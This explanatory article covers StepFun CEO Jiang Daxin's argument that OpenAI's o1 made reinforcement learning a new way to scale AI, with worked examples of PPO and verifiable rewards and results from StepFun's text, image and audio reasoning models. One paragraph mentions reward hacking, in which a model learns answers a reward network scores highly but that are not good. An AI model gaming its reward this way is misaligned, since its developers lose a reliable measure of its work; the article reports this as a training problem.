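# Jiang Daxin on reasoning models and reinforcement learning after OpenAI's o1

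## Who Jiang Daxin is and how reasoning models are trained

Jiang Daxin (姜大昕) is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of StepFun, a Shanghai company that builds large AI models for text, images and sound. Jiang earned a doctorate from the State University of New York at Buffalo, taught at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and joined Microsoft Research Asia in 2007, according to Tech Buzz China's *JIANG Daxin (姜大昕)* (2026). Jiang spent sixteen years at Microsoft, becoming a corporate vice president and chief scientist of its Search Technology Center Asia, though Pandaily's *Microsoft Global Partner Jiang Daxin Starts A Large-scale Modeling Business* places the chief scientist post at Microsoft Research Asia. StepFun was founded in April 2023. In January 2026 Yin Qi, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, became StepFun's chairman. Yin handles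 strategy, fundraising and a new line of phones, while Jiang still runs research and daily operations, according to *阶跃星辰* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅).

In September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1, Jiang argued that o1 had opened a new way to scale AI. o1 was an early reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Jiang's argument depends on how training such a model differs from earlier training.

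### Learning by imitation

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers feed the network existing text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that continues text much as its writers would have.

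That is imitation learning, because the model always learns to match text that already exists. Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes next, uses the same penalty but trains only on selected pairs of questions and good answers.

Imitation has two weaknesses as a way to teach reasoning. People tend to leave false starts and checking out of their written solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argue that human-written answers are therefore not always the best examples for a model to learn from. The penalty used in training also does not depend on whether the final answer is right. A model that reproduces the style of a proof but gets one digit wrong is penalized for only one token, even if that digit ruins the answer.

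### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the target text with a score, called the reward. The model writes its own answers, and training adjusts it toward those that earn a reward. A reward is verifiable when a check can compute it. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, defines the basic case as a verifier that takes a prompt and an answer and returns 0 or 1. For instance, the verifier might check whether a computer program passes its unit tests or whether a mathematical answer matches the known one.

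*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project by StepFun and Tsinghua University that Jiang co-authored, describes a complete recipe of this sort. The team started from a pretrained model with no fine-tuning. In each round, the model writes 64 answers to each of 128 problems, or 8,192 in total. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, with no reward for layout or style.

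The next step is to decide how much credit each answer deserves, because the model learns little from a correct answer to an easy problem. A second network, the value model, predicts the reward from the problem and whatever the model has written so far. The advantage is the reward minus this prediction. The general formula also has a discount γ and a smoothing factor λ, but Hu and colleagues set both to 1, which reduces it to this difference. If 16 of the 64 answers to a problem are correct and the value model predicts 0.25 at the start, the opening tokens of a correct answer have an advantage of 0.75 and those of a wrong answer −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answer more probable and those in the wrong one less probable.

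This way of assigning credit is crude. If a good step halfway through raises the prediction to 0.8, the tokens after it sensibly get only 0.2, but the tokens in a useless detour before it get the full 0.75. A faulty argument that happens to reach the right number is also rewarded. StepFun later tried to fix the second problem. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a small model for images and text, describes a second language model that acts as the verifier and penalises correct answers reached by unsound reasoning.

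The choice of problems matters too. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions, which their checker could not grade reliably. They also removed problems that a model solved too often or never solved. If all 64 attempts at a problem score zero, training has no better answer to reinforce.

Before this, the standard method was RL from human feedback, in which a network learns to predict which answers people like and its prediction serves as the reward. A model in training can learn to produce answers that this network scores highly but that aren't good, which is called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models in their first reasoning experiment for that reason. They also acknowledge that scaling up pure RL remained an open problem for writing and other tasks whose answers can't be checked reliably.

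### One update with PPO

An advantage gives the direction of a change but not its safe size. If training pushes too hard on one batch of answers, the model can lose abilities it had. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm on which StepFun built its reasoning work, limits the push. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. Training maximises this quantity:

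$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

Here θ is the weights of the model, which is called the policy in RL, and t is a position in an answer. p_old is the probability the model gave the token at that position when it wrote the answer. p_new is the probability it gives the same token with its current weights, after the same problem and preceding text. The ratio ρ_t is p_new divided by p_old. Â_t is the advantage, and ε is the clip, usually 0.2. The function clip(·) forces the ratio into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and Ê_t is an average over all tokens in the batch.

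If a token had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote the answer and its advantage is 1, its term starts at 1, because the new and old models are identical and the ratio is 1. The first adjustment raises the token's probability. If it reaches 0.30 after several adjustments on the same batch, the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term is then 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1 = 1.2, and the formula uses the smaller. The result is 1.2 at any probability above 0.24, so this token's term no longer contributes to raising its probability.

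The minimum matters because it makes the limit one-sided, as the four possible cases show:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Smaller value | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no further push |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | pushes probability up |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | pushes probability down |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no further push |

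Clipping stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved far in the right direction, but still applies the full correction if it has moved in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that the untrained policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with a clip of 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit. The second score is worse than no training, mostly because of a collapse on one task.

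The claim that StepFun uses PPO needs some qualification. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu and colleagues set the clip to 0.2 but update the policy only once per batch, so the ratio is still 1 at the update and clipping has almost no effect. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* gives the clipped formula, then describes a variant that omits the standard ratio weighting.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a larger StepFun language model trained with a method called MIS-PO. The software that generates answers quickly and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and these differences compound over a very long answer. To limit the effect, MIS-PO gives a token full weight if the two probabilities agree within a factor of two and otherwise ignores it, instead of scaling the token's influence by a ratio. It also discards whole answers in which the probabilities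 have drifted too far apart on average. In StepFun's own comparison over about 5,000 training steps, MIS-PO gave a much steadier signal than PPO.

DeepSeek instead used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clip but drops the value model. GRPO scores each answer against the others to the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. With 16 correct answers out of 64, a correct one gets about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The choice between PPO and GRPO seems to matter less than PPO's λ setting. In the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics task with λ at its common default of 0.95, but nearly caught up at 1.0. Hu and colleagues had also found that 1.0 worked better.

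### System 1 and System 2

Jiang describes what this training adds using the psychological terms "System 1" and "System 2". Daniel Kahneman took these labels from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West and made them famous in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is fast, automatic thinking, such as recognizing anger in a face or answering 2 + 2. System 2 is slow thinking that needs attention, such as working out 17 × 24 without paper.

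The two systems conflict in a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10. Most people who find the right answer have stopped to check. Kahneman described the two systems as useful fictions, not parts of the brain.

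The labels fit language models even more loosely, because the same network may either answer at once or first write a thousand tokens of reasoning. When it writes out its reasoning, the network runs many more times and can use what it has already written. The measurable difference is inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering.

### What OpenAI and DeepSeek published

OpenAI quantified that difference in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024. It plots o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, against compute. Accuracy rises with both the amount of RL training and the time the model spends on each answer. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute used.

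On the 2024 exam, GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems (9.3% according to an appendix). o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when the most common of 64 answers counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. The gain was smaller on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where o1 scored 90.8% and GPT-4o scored 88.0%. Human raters did not prefer o1's preview version on some ordinary writing tasks.

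OpenAI did not describe the algorithm and hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, but it published some samples. In one, the model has to break a cipher from a single example. It notes that the coded words are twice as long as the plain ones, tries taking every other letter, then tries adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, and then finds that averaging each pair's positions gives the right letter. For example, o is 15 and y is 25, which average to 20, or T. Later it counts 22 letters in a word that has 20, gets stuck on a leftover letter, and recounts. People rarely include such false starts and corrections in their write-ups.

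DeepSeek supplied much of the missing method in January 2025. Guo and colleagues applied RL directly to a pretrained model, with one reward for correct answers and another for putting the working in its proper place. Over thousands of steps, this model, R1-Zero, improved on the same AIME from 15.6% to 71.0% with a single attempt, and reached 86.7% by majority vote. (A later revision of the paper gives 77.9% instead of 71.0%.) Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it came to recheck its work and change its approach without being fine-tuned on examples of either. But its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, by alternating fine-tuning on selected examples with further RL.

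| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | Codeforces rating (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 50.6% | 808 |
| o1 (September 2024) | 74.4% | 77.3% | 1,673 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 71.0% | 73.3% | 1,444 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |

The programming ratings are only roughly comparable, since DeepSeek lists the September version of o1 at 1,843.

R1-Zero is the clearest evidence that RL with a simple check can produce long, self-correcting reasoning, but it does not show that RL can do so from nothing. Guo and colleagues note that the base model's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. RL selected from what the model had already learned from that text. Imitation also remained useful. Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, scored 72.6% on the AIME after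 DeepSeek fine-tuned it on reasoning written by R1, compared with 47.0% when RL was applied to it directly.

These results are now dated. By late 2026, RL on chains of thought is routine. The strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

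## Jiang's case that o1 opened a new way to scale AI

Jiang made the case in September 2024 at Alibaba's Apsara conference, a week after OpenAI announced o1. He appeared on stage with Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, and Zhu Jun, chief scientist of Shengshu AI, which makes video-generation models.

The Chinese transcript came out on 19 September 2024, and 网易's *o1发布后，信息量最大的圆桌对话* (2026) reprints it. The English version, Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*, is a loose translation. It describes OpenAI training a "strawberry-picking model", but Strawberry was the name of the OpenAI project that led to o1, according to Sequoia Capital, an investment firm that interviewed three of the researchers. Jiang probably meant a reasoning model where the English has "generalizable inference model", since the Chinese word 推理 can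 mean either reasoning or inference.

In Chinese, Jiang opened by saying that o1 proved for the first time (第一次证明了) that a language model can have the slow thinking of the human brain, which Jiang equated with System 2. The claim is weaker in English. Jiang then made two arguments.

Jiang said GPT models were confined to System 1 thinking because they only predicted the next token. GPT-4 could break a hard problem into smaller steps, but it followed a single line of reasoning. o1 could explore several paths, reflect, correct its mistakes and keep trying until it reached the right answer. Jiang attributed this to combining imitation learning with RL.

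Jiang's other point was about scaling, which means getting better results from a method by using more compute, data or parameters (the model's weights). He said o1 had taken a huge step toward scaling reinforcement learning (RL) for general use. DeepMind's earlier systems had been very successful, he said, but each did one thing. AlphaGo played Go, and AlphaFold predicted protein structures. AlphaFold is a poor example of RL, because DeepMind trained it mainly to reproduce protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. AlphaGo fits the argument better because it improved by playing against itself. Jiang thought o1 was immature and found that exciting, because it meant OpenAI had only begun to develop this approach.

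### Several paths, one token at a time

Jiang's first argument mixes up how a model writes with how developers train it. RL changes the training, but a reasoning model still writes one token at a time, as GPT-4 did. Each sample chain of thought that OpenAI published with o1 is one continuous text. The model tries one path, writes that it doesn't work, and starts on the next.

The training signal and the length of the generated text changed. Rewarding the final answer reinforces a wrong turn followed by a correction if the answer is right, and a long chain of thought leaves room for both the wrong turn and the correction. In an October 2024 talk, OpenAI researchers likewise said that o1 learned through RL to break problems into sub-steps and correct errors. Real branching, where a program samples many separate answers and takes a vote, happens outside the model and also works with GPT-4.

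In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu and colleagues tried to measure reflection directly. They looked for answers containing "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" or "however", and found that the correct ones were consistently longer than the average answer. They interpreted this as the model using extra thinking time to get things right. I would be wary of that interpretation based on this result alone, but the paper has better evidence for it.

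Longer answers are more likely to contain any given word, so length alone explains part of the difference. But around training step 680, reward and answer length both began to rise faster, and when the team read answers from before and after that point, it found clearer reflection in the later ones.

### What Jiang expected it to cost

The moderator, Zhang Peng, asked what the new method would mean for compute and data. Jiang was certain that demand for inference-time compute would rise sharply. The compute needed for an answer grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so a reasoned answer of 20,000 tokens would take about forty times as much as a direct answer of 500. Jiang also expected that faster chips would be needed, because each query to o1 could take several seconds.

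Several seconds is now a short time for a reasoning model to think. 爱范儿's *阶跃 Step 5 登场，实测后我发现它专治 AI「雷霆大思考」* (2026), a review on a Chinese technology site, criticizes flagship reasoning models that think for tens of minutes while the cost rises. It presents Step 5, which StepFun released on 1 December 2026, as a solution.

Jiang was also certain that RL training would need more and more compute. In RL the model generates its own training data, so the supply has no fixed limit. In the English transcript, Jiang says that demand would grow "non-linearly". One possible explanation is that token use depends on both the number of attempts and their length, so twice as many attempts, each twice as long, would use four times as many tokens.

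Jiang said, for example, that OpenAI had used tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips for several months. He also said o1 probably ran on H100s when answering. Both were estimates by an outsider.

The open question for Jiang was whether models also had to get bigger. Many people believed that growth beyond GPT-4, which Jiang put at about a trillion parameters, brought diminishing returns. But if a larger model found better lines of reasoning during RL, the extra size might pay for itself. A lot of money depends on this, because training compute C is roughly proportional to the number of parameters N times the number of training tokens D:

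$$C \propto N \times D$$

Doubling either the parameters or the data doubles the compute. With the parameters fixed, ten times the data takes ten times the compute. If the parameters have to grow tenfold as well, the compute grows a hundredfold. Jiang thought the industry might return to this "quadratic" growth.

Jiang expected RL to use a small amount of human-made data and a large amount of machine-generated data. The data's quality would depend on how it was generated and on the ability of the base model, the pretrained model from which RL starts.

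### What Zhu Jun and Yang Zhilin added

Zhu agreed that o1 was a qualitative leap but was more cautious about its scope. Zhu placed o1 at L2, and only for some specific tasks, on a five-level scale of chatbots (L1), reasoners (L2), agents (L3), innovators (L4) and systems that coordinate whole organisations (L5).

Zhu saw rewards as the difficulty. They are easy to define for proving theorems or writing code, but harder for driving a car or writing a story, where what counts as good is ambiguous and often subjective. Rewarding good reasoning as well as good answers is harder still, because experts have to label every step. Zhu saw no clear path to general use yet, though better simulators might make it faster to transfer methods between fields than it was after AlphaGo.

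This is a serious objection to Jiang's second argument. OpenAI's o1 was good evidence that a single recipe can work on many kinds of problems with checkable answers, but that doesn't establish that the recipe works where nobody can write a check for the answer.

Yang was interested in how far AI could scale. People had worried that the best text on the internet was running out, and before o1 it was unclear whether RL could keep scaling alongside pretraining. Yang thought o1 showed that this was at least feasible, and said the result could decide whether AI raises productivity by 5–10% or multiplies it. But Yang also said that o1's gains were less linear and less certain than GPT-4's, which had scaled predictably. As a small example, Hu and colleagues did not predict the sudden change at step 680 in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and were still investigating its cause when they published.

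Yang also expected inference to grow faster than training, and thought the delay would shift products from instant chat toward assistants that take longer over a task.

### StepFun's first attempt

StepFun released its first reasoning model, Step Reasoner mini (Step R-mini), in January 2025. 机器之心, a Chinese AI news site, reported that it scored two points higher than OpenAI's o1-mini on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and beat o1-preview on the programming test LiveCodeBench. StepFun trained it with on-policy RL, where each update uses only answers generated by the current version of the model. On very complex tasks, it could generate 50,000 tokens of reasoning.

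StepFun listed four things it was scaling: RL, data quality, inference-time compute and model size. It said model size was still the core of System 2, though four months earlier Jiang had left the question of parameters open on stage.

StepFun also said heavy use of RL had made the model good at literature as well as science. The evidence in the report is thin. In one test, the model had to find the line of a Li Bai poem that contains both a number and its multiple. It rejected a tempting line with only one number, 48,000, and chose one with "thousand" and "ten thousand". The reasoning is good, but the question has one right answer, so Zhu's objection still stands. In another test, the model solved a university entrance exam problem correctly, then worked through it twice more to check. The model uses its extra tokens on this kind of checking, which Jiang had praised in o1.

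### Open-Reasoner-Zero

*Open-Reasoner-Zero*, released in early 2025, is a better test because Hu and colleagues published the code, data and weights. Their largest run started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, and used plain PPO. They dropped a common penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and found that training went better without it. After 1,100 steps on a pool of 129,000 problems, they trained the model for 100 more steps on about 13,000 problems that it had solved in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts.

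| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.0% | 31.0% | 12.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 1.5 billion | 3.5% | 58.0% | 16.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7 billion | 17.9% | 81.4% | 36.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32 billion | 48.1% | 92.2% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek's RL run on the same 32-billion base | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

The last two rows are effectively a tie. The AIME benchmark combines two exams with 30 problems in total, so 1.1 points is a third of one problem. More strikingly, Hu and colleagues needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, though the compute per step can vary, so the reduction in compute may have been smaller.

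The run matches Jiang's forecast about data quite well. At 8,192 answers a step, the model wrote about 9.8 million answers over 1,200 steps, or 76 for every problem in the pool. Unlike in AlphaGo's self-play, where the opponent improves along with the player, the problems stay the same and somebody has to supply them. Good problems with known answers are still scarce, even though a model can generate unlimited answers. When the team trained on a small academic set such as MATH, performance soon levelled off, while the larger and more varied set kept producing gains.

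The table is weaker evidence for the benefit of more parameters than it looks, because the larger base models were already better before RL and only the largest got the extra 100 steps. Its models are also far smaller than the trillion parameters Jiang was asking about. *Ring-Zero* (2026) later applied RL to a base model of that size.

The improvement also showed some sign of generalizing. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many subjects, the score rose from 55.1% for the base model to 74.4%, although Hu and colleagues had excluded multiple-choice questions from training. Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 69.2%. On the older and easier MMLU, the score rose only from 83.3% to 84.9%.

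### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach a right answer through faulty reasoning in *PRIME*, a StepFun paper that Jiang co-wrote. They collected university-level problems in science, mathematics and engineering, had a range of models answer them, and asked 18 experts to judge both the answer and the derivation. In 16.98% of the responses, the answer was right but the derivation was flawed.

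The share may well be lower among ordinary answers, because the team deliberately chose hard cases for the benchmark. They had a language model check each answer eight times and kept only the answers on which its verdicts differed.

The resulting 2,530 examples test verifiers, the programs or models that decide whether an answer earns a reward. When judging the answer and derivation together, the best verifier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 88.6% of the time. Math-Verify, the rule-based checker that Hu and colleagues had used, was right 65.9% of the time. It scored only 67.7% on final answers alone, so many of its errors came from failing to recognise correct answers. It was probably more reliable in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, which left out the kinds of problem that Math-Verify graded poorly.

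Wang and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a verifier that gave a reward only if the answer was right and the derivation was sound. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this added 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025. Verifiers that scored higher on *PRIME* also produced better models, with an R² above 0.92.

This partly addresses Zhu's worry about cost, because a language model can judge a whole derivation during training and experts are needed only to decide which verifier to trust. The approach still relies on problems with a known answer.

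### Does RL teach anything new?

Jiang said RL gave language models an ability they had lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the RL methods of the time did not produce fundamentally new reasoning, and that the trained models' abilities stayed within those of their base models.

The argument rests on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

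$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. RL raises the first to 60% and lowers the second to zero:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After RL | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is fifteen times better with one attempt, but the base model does better with 256 because it can still occasionally solve both. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the pattern in dispute, in which RL often improved the first attempt without widening the range of problems a model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed that range.

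*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding for standard RL and attributes it to the lack of reward on problems the model never solves, where it most needs something new. The paper argues that this is a fault of the training method, and that RL with a curriculum, an ordering of what the model practises, can get past the limit. The final 100 training steps of *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, on problems the model rarely solved, were a crude version of the same idea. But Hu and colleagues reported average accuracy over 16 attempts, which can't show whether the limit moved.

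The measure also overstates base models' ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the correct one about 23% of the time in 256 tries. Models don't guess at random, but the lucky answers in *PRIME* are a reason not to count every correct answer as a solved problem.

RL can still be very useful if Yue and colleagues are right, since raising first-attempt success from 2% to 60% can turn a useless tool into a good one. But their result is harder to reconcile with Jiang's idea of RL as a new way to scale. If RL can only bring out what the base model can already do, more RL eventually stops helping, and developers have to pay for better base models too. That would be an expensive answer to Jiang's open question about parameters. Yue and colleagues suggested that the limit might come from poor exploration or from the lack of repeated interaction with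 an environment, both of which can change.

### From trend to paradigm

On stage at Apsara, Jiang was already calling o1 a new paradigm. In May 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 and StepFun's own first models, Jiang judged that reasoning models had gone from a trend to a paradigm. That accurately described what AI companies were doing. Lin Junyang, a leading figure behind Alibaba's Qwen models who left the company in March 2026, later described 2024 and 2025 as the period of reasoning, when RL grew from a light addition to fine-tuning into a large engineering problem of its own. Fast answers remained in demand, though. Alibaba tried to combine thinking and direct answering in Qwen3, then went back to separate versions because many customers with large batches of work wanted cheap, controllable replies.

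## Whether slow thinking carries over to images and sound

In May 2025 Jiang said that a newer and less noticed task was to bring reasoning into multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. One of his examples was naming the stadium in a photograph of a football match, which requires a model to pick out details in the picture and connect them to facts it has learned about stadiums and teams. His other example treated painting as a chain of thought, in which a model would have to look at its own unfinished picture and revise it.

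StepFun built several models that reason about images or sound. Step-R1-V-Mini, Step 3, Step-Audio-R1 and STEP3-VL-10B don't generate images, so their results are relevant to the football example but not to painting.

### Step-R1-V-Mini

StepFun released Step-R1-V-Mini in April 2025, three months after its text-only Step R-mini. The new model takes images and text and answers in text. Its launch page, *Step-R1-V-Mini*, describes two changes to training.

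One was RL on images and text together, using PPO with verifiable rewards "in the image space". StepFun doesn't explain how the rewards are verified. It says the method generalized better than approaches such as direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

StepFun also changed the training data. Few image problems come with a signal that can serve as a reward, so it generated a large synthetic set using feedback from an environment. It trained text and image reasoning together on this data to reduce what it calls a seesaw, where one ability gets worse as the other improves.

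The launch page includes Jiang's football example. Given a user's photo of the SAIC Pudong Football Stadium, the model worked out the location from colours and objects and guessed which teams were playing. Match records confirmed the guess. This is a nice demonstration but weak evidence, because StepFun chose it and the model may simply have recognised a stadium that appeared often in its training data.

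The main benchmark was *MATH-Vision* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,040 competition problems with pictures. Its leaderboard lists StepFun's Step-R1-V-Mini at 56.6% on 5 April 2025. StepFun advertised the model as first in China, where the nearest earlier entry was Moonshot's Kimi k1.6 Preview, at 53.3% in March. OpenAI's o1 was ahead at 60.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 73.3%. Step-R1-V-Mini's lead among Chinese models lasted about five weeks, until ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL scored 68.7% on 12 May.

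The scores by subject are more informative than the ranking:

| MATH-Vision subject | People | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Step-R1-V-Mini (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles | 33.5% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| Areas | 47.2% | 29.8% | 65.8% |
| Lengths | 73.5% | 30.1% | 69.3% |
| Descriptive geometry | 91.3% | 24.0% | 33.7% |
| Counting | 98.5% | 22.4% | 28.4% |
| Topology | 99.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| All 16 subjects | 68.8% | 30.4% | 56.6% |

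Step-R1-V-Mini beat people at finding angles and areas, where most of the work is calculation once the figure is clear. It did very badly at counting, which people find almost trivial. It scored 49 points higher on angles than GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning, but only 6 points higher on counting. On topology, the two models probably differed by a single question, since their scores fit 8 and 7 correct out of 23. The models come from different companies, so we can't attribute the whole difference to reasoning. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if RL had improved calculation and left perception mostly unchanged.

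An independent ranking by Zhenhui Jiang, Yi Lu and colleagues, *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, was less favorable, giving Step-R1-V-Mini a score of 80, tied for 11th. The ranking includes GPT-5, so it dates from August 2025 or later. GPT-5 came first with 91. GPT-4.1 came second with 90 and GPT-4o scored 84, and neither is a reasoning model, so long reasoning wasn't necessary for a high score on those questions.

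### How a misread picture can earn a reward

Rewarding only the final answer gives a weak signal about perception. Suppose a model reads a picture correctly with probability p. It then gets the right answer with probability r after a correct reading and g after a misreading. The chance of a reward is

$$P(\text{reward}) = p\,r + (1-p)\,g$$

and the share of rewarded answers that contain a misreading is

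$$\frac{(1-p)\,g}{p\,r+(1-p)\,g}$$

If p = 0.5, r = 0.6 and g = 0.25 (a blind guess among four options), the model earns a reward 42.5% of the time, and 29% of its rewarded answers contain a misreading, which training then reinforces. Correct readings still earn more reward on average, 0.6 compared with 0.25, so training pushes in the right direction. But if the model is bad at the later steps and r is only 0.3, the difference shrinks from 0.35 to 0.05. If p is zero, no attempt contains a correct reading for training to reinforce.

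Conversely, if the model describes a diagram perfectly but gets the answer wrong because of an arithmetic slip, the reward is zero, and training can make the good description less likely too.

*R1-VL* (2025) addresses this by rewarding intermediate steps. It uses rules, rather than a separately trained model, to score whether the steps are accurate and the reasoning is valid.

StepFun later took a more direct approach for some tasks. For STEP3-VL-10B, it rewarded the model for locating objects, using measures such as the overlap between the model's box and the correct one:

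$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both boxes}}{\text{area in either box}}$$

If both boxes are 10 by 10 and the model's is 2 units too far right, they overlap on 80 of the 120 square units they cover together, which gives a score of 0.67. A more accurate box earns a higher reward, so training rewards the perception itself.

For general image questions, *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. This model only reads text, so it can reject a conclusion that doesn't follow, but it can't check a claim about the image itself, such as how many objects are in it.

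### The promised Step R1 and Step 3

Jiang planned a larger reasoning model. In *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments*, Zhang (2025) reported on 9 May 2025 that Jiang had said a full-powered Step R1 would come out within two to three months. StepFun does not appear to have released a model under that name.

StepFun instead launched Step 3 eleven weeks later. Li (2025), in *阶跃星辰发布新一代基模Step 3 将面向全球开源*, reported the launch on 25 July and a plan to publish the model on 31 July. StepFun billed it as the strongest open multimodal reasoning model. The timing and description suggest Step 3 replaced Step R1, although Jiang presented it as the successor to the company's base models, Step 1 and Step 2. Jiang said reasoning models had become mainstream and performed much better, but asked whether performance was the same as value to customers.

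Step 3 has 321 billion parameters and uses 38 billion of them for each token. StepFun's *Step3* gives these results from July 2025:

| Model | MATH-Vision | MMMU (university subjects) | SimpleVQA (facts about pictures) | AIME 2025 (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 64.8% | 74.2% | 62.2% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 72.8% | 82.9% | 59.8% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 81.7% | 66.8% | 88.0% |

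Step 3 scored 8.2 points higher than Step-R1-V-Mini on MATH-Vision but was well behind the best closed models. It beat o3 on SimpleVQA, though StepFun itself ran that test on o3.

The more important result, from StepFun's list of known issues, is that visual perception got less accurate as textual reasoning improved during long multimodal reasoning training. StepFun said it had effectively reduced this seesaw in Step-R1-V-Mini. The problem considerably qualifies Jiang's claim, because although reasoning did carry over to problems with pictures, training for it could make the model perceive them less accurately.

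### Why audio models did better without thinking

Slow thinking was harder to carry over to sound. *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (Tian, Zhang et al., November 2025), which Jiang co-wrote, begins with the finding that existing audio models did better with little or no reasoning and became less accurate as their reasoning got longer. This happened across different designs, training methods and model sizes.

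They concluded from case studies that the models were reasoning about a transcript or caption instead of the sound. A model asked why a song was melancholy might point to sad lyrics when the better evidence was a minor key and a falling melody. They blamed the training data, because developers had usually taught audio models to reason with chains of thought written by text models, which had no access to sound.

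Before the remedy, the team gave the model a basic ability to reason, through fine-tuning and then RL on mathematics, code and logic. It then repeated a cycle called modality-grounded reasoning distillation:

1. Choose questions that depend on the sound itself, such as its pitch, rhythm or timbre.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each. Keep those that mention acoustic features, reason coherently and, where a known answer exists, get it right.
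3. Fine-tune the model on the answers that pass, along with text reasoning so that it doesn't lose that ability.
4. Run RL on audio and text problems.

For audio, a correct answer earned a reward of 0.8, and including any reasoning earned 0.2, even if the answer was wrong.

The results, from November 2025, compare the new model with StepFun's previous one:

| Test | Step-Audio 2 | Step-Audio-R1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
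|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio (spoken logic problems) | 59.1% | 98.7% | 92.1% |
| Spoken MQA (spoken mathematics) | 88.8% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| MMSU (spoken language) | 64.3% | 75.9% | 82.9% |
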